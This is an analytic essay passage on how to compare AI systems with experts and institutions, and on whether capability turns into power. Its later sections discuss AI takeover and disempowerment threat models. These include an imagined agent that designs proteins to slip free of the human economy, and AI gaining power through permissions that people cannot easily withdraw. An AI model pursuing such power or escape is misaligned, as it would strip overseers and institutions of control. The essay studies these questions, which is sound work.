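Science is a harder case. Chollet claims that it has advanced at a steady rate for decades even though the number of scientists has grown. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history, but blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified agent. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* also blames poor organisation, and reports that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so the total number of advances hardly changed.

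Another commenter, a physicist, thinks the easy discoveries have already been made. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were simple enough for many laboratories to do. Within a few years, a publishable result required a delicate stack of several materials and great skill. The counts may also mislead, since lists of great advances tend to include only a limited number per decade. An AI could move much faster if the main obstacle is bureaucracy, which it could avoid, but if the remaining problems are harder, they will be harder for AI too. Nobody has separated the two causes well enough to say how hard the scientific community would be to outmatch.

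Yudkowsky lists advantages an AI might have over a company, including faster thought, one large mind instead of many small ones, and copies that cooperate perfectly. The experiments with teams of agents suggest that copies would not automatically cooperate perfectly. Yudkowsky also points out that companies face rivals, governments and public opinion, and that their directors worry about going to prison. Even if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the benefit would go to people who hadn't taken the risk.

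These restraints are a reason not to infer that AI would be as manageable as a corporation. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander's reply to the writer Ted Chiang, describes both as non-human systems that relentlessly pursue a goal. But systems that share that trait can still differ enormously in strength.

### Four claims and their references

Claims about outmatching people and institutions need different references, depending on what the AI is supposed to do.

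| Claim: AI can... | Human reference | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| replace a professional | A typical expert in that job | The whole job, with the usual tools |
| solve what nobody has solved | The field's record | Proof that the solution is new and correct |
| do an organisation's work | The organisation's output | Several months, at equal cost |
| prevail over an organisation that resists | Its active defenders | Freedom to respond, and AI of their own |

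An employer who considers replacing an accountant with AI would otherwise hire another accountant, so the right comparison is a typical accountant. The best of ten would be too strict a standard, and a composite expert would have knowledge the job doesn't require, such as Palmyrene. But the test should cover the whole job. In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points out that passing the bar exam is different from doing a lawyer's work. If the AI is to replace a long-serving employee, the reference should also be someone who knows the workplace, as METR's maintainers did and its contractors did not.

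A sample of experts is useless as a reference for an unsolved problem because they would all score zero. One correct solution is enough to support the claim, however much it cost and however many attempts failed. The failed attempts matter for a broader claim, such as that AI is better than mathematicians at mathematics.

A test of an organisation's work needs to last several months because some of the difficulty appears only with time. Clients change their minds, early mistakes cause later ones, and someone has to remember why the team made a decision months earlier. The AI and the organisation should cost the same, because either could otherwise win by spending more, and the AI's cost should include the people who supervise it.

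Suppose a firm of 20 people costs $3 million a year. An AI system does 60% of the firm's work for $200,000 in computing, plus $600,000 for four people who check and correct its output. The AI does more than twice as much work per dollar, and many customers would prefer it for that reason. But this doesn't show that it can do all of the firm's work. Spending the remaining $2.2 million on more computing would help only if the AI could already do the tasks in the other 40%.

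When an organisation resists, the result depends on what both sides do. Its staff can change passwords, disconnect machines, call the police or ask another company for help. A test on an undefended network leaves out these responses. The defenders in a test also need AI, because real defenders will have it. Without it, the test would measure the AI being tested against an organisation from several years ago.

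The number of attacks also matters. If an organisation has an independent 97% chance of repelling each attack, there is still a 95% chance that at least one of 100 attacks will succeed. A useful test would therefore run long enough to show whether the defenders learn faster than the attacker.

### Two steps that do not follow

An AI can outperform the best individual in an institution and still produce less than the institution as a whole. Suppose the best engineer at an aircraft company completes one unit of design work a week and an AI completes 20. The company employs 1,000 engineers who are half as productive as the best one, and loses half of their effort to meetings and misunderstandings. It still completes 250 units a week, more than 12 times as many as the AI.

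Thirteen copies of the AI would overtake the company if they could divide the work without losing efficiency. That claim needs separate evidence about how well copies cooperate on a large design.

An institution's work can also differ in kind from a contest's. OpenAI's system beat every finalist in the 2026 AtCoder algorithm contest, where the world's best programmers worked on seven-hour puzzles. But when Epoch AI tried to automate its own work, it found that AI could not take over from a small research group.

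An AI that loses to the best team can still threaten institutions. The human team that beat every AI team at NeuroGrid was the best of 958, and few hospitals or town councils have anyone that good. An attacker can also look for the weakest target. An AI that could break into only 5% of companies, and none of the best ones, could still break into 500 out of 10,000.

An AI can also threaten an institution without attacking it. A translation agency with the best translators in the country may still go out of business if most customers are happy with slightly worse translations at a hundredth of the price. In that case, the relevant comparison is with what customers will accept for their money.

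### Capability and power

Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to carry it out, while power includes having those means. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, power is the ability to modify one's environment, and it matters more than intelligence for judging AI's effects. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts money and control of general-purpose technologies, such as computing and energy generation, as power because they help with a wide range of goals.

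Institutions have a good deal of such power. A bank has deposits and a licence, a court can have people arrested, and an electricity company owns the lines. DeepMind's model makes better track forecasts than the National Hurricane Center, but it cannot issue a warning that millions of people will act on, as the Center can. MLE-bench, Cybench, FrontierMath and Zero Energy don't measure this power, because the evaluators supply the computers, the accounts and the permission to act, and then see what the AI does with them.

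Much of the dispute over AI risk is about whether capability leads to power. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* uses a diagram from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to locate the disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable model is more powerful, or inevitably will be. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and rules can keep a more capable model from becoming more powerful.

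The AI Futures Project finds their distinction unhelpful. It cites a half-joking paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a person. Size, like intelligence, is hard to define in borderline cases, but a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. This is a good answer to the claim that greater intelligence is meaningless, but not to the point about power, because a brilliant mind with no money, allies or access to machines may be able to do very little.

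Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently capable mind could get what it lacked. In his reply to Chollet, he imagines an agent that can design proteins to order, build its own biological machinery, and stop depending on the human economy. If AI could do that, an institution's money and legal authority would offer little protection. But the agent would first need a laboratory, or people willing to work in one for it, so its early steps would still depend on human institutions, which would have some chance to refuse if they recognised what it was doing.

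Institutions may also give AI power without it having to outperform anyone. The AI Futures Project recalls press reports that an AI model may have suggested the formula for US tariffs in 2025, because several popular models proposed a similar one when asked. If the reports were right, a chatbot influenced world trade without having to outperform economists, but the government denied them.

It is hard to tell how much of this is happening. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The questions differed, and both figures are now old. Neither figure separates doctors who check a chatbot's suggestions, and so keep the decision, from those who always accept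 them and have in effect given it away.

To measure an AI's power, researchers would have to look at what it may do without approval, such as how much it can spend, which contracts it can sign and which machines it can switch off. They would also need to know how quickly people could withdraw those permissions and what would stop working if they did. A company that could no longer pay its staff without an AI would find it hard to withdraw the AI's permissions, even if the AI were no better at payroll than the clerks it replaced.

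Bales treats whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it as a separate question. Both sides can become richer through trade, but an institution can lose ground in a lawsuit, an election or a war only because its opponent has become stronger.
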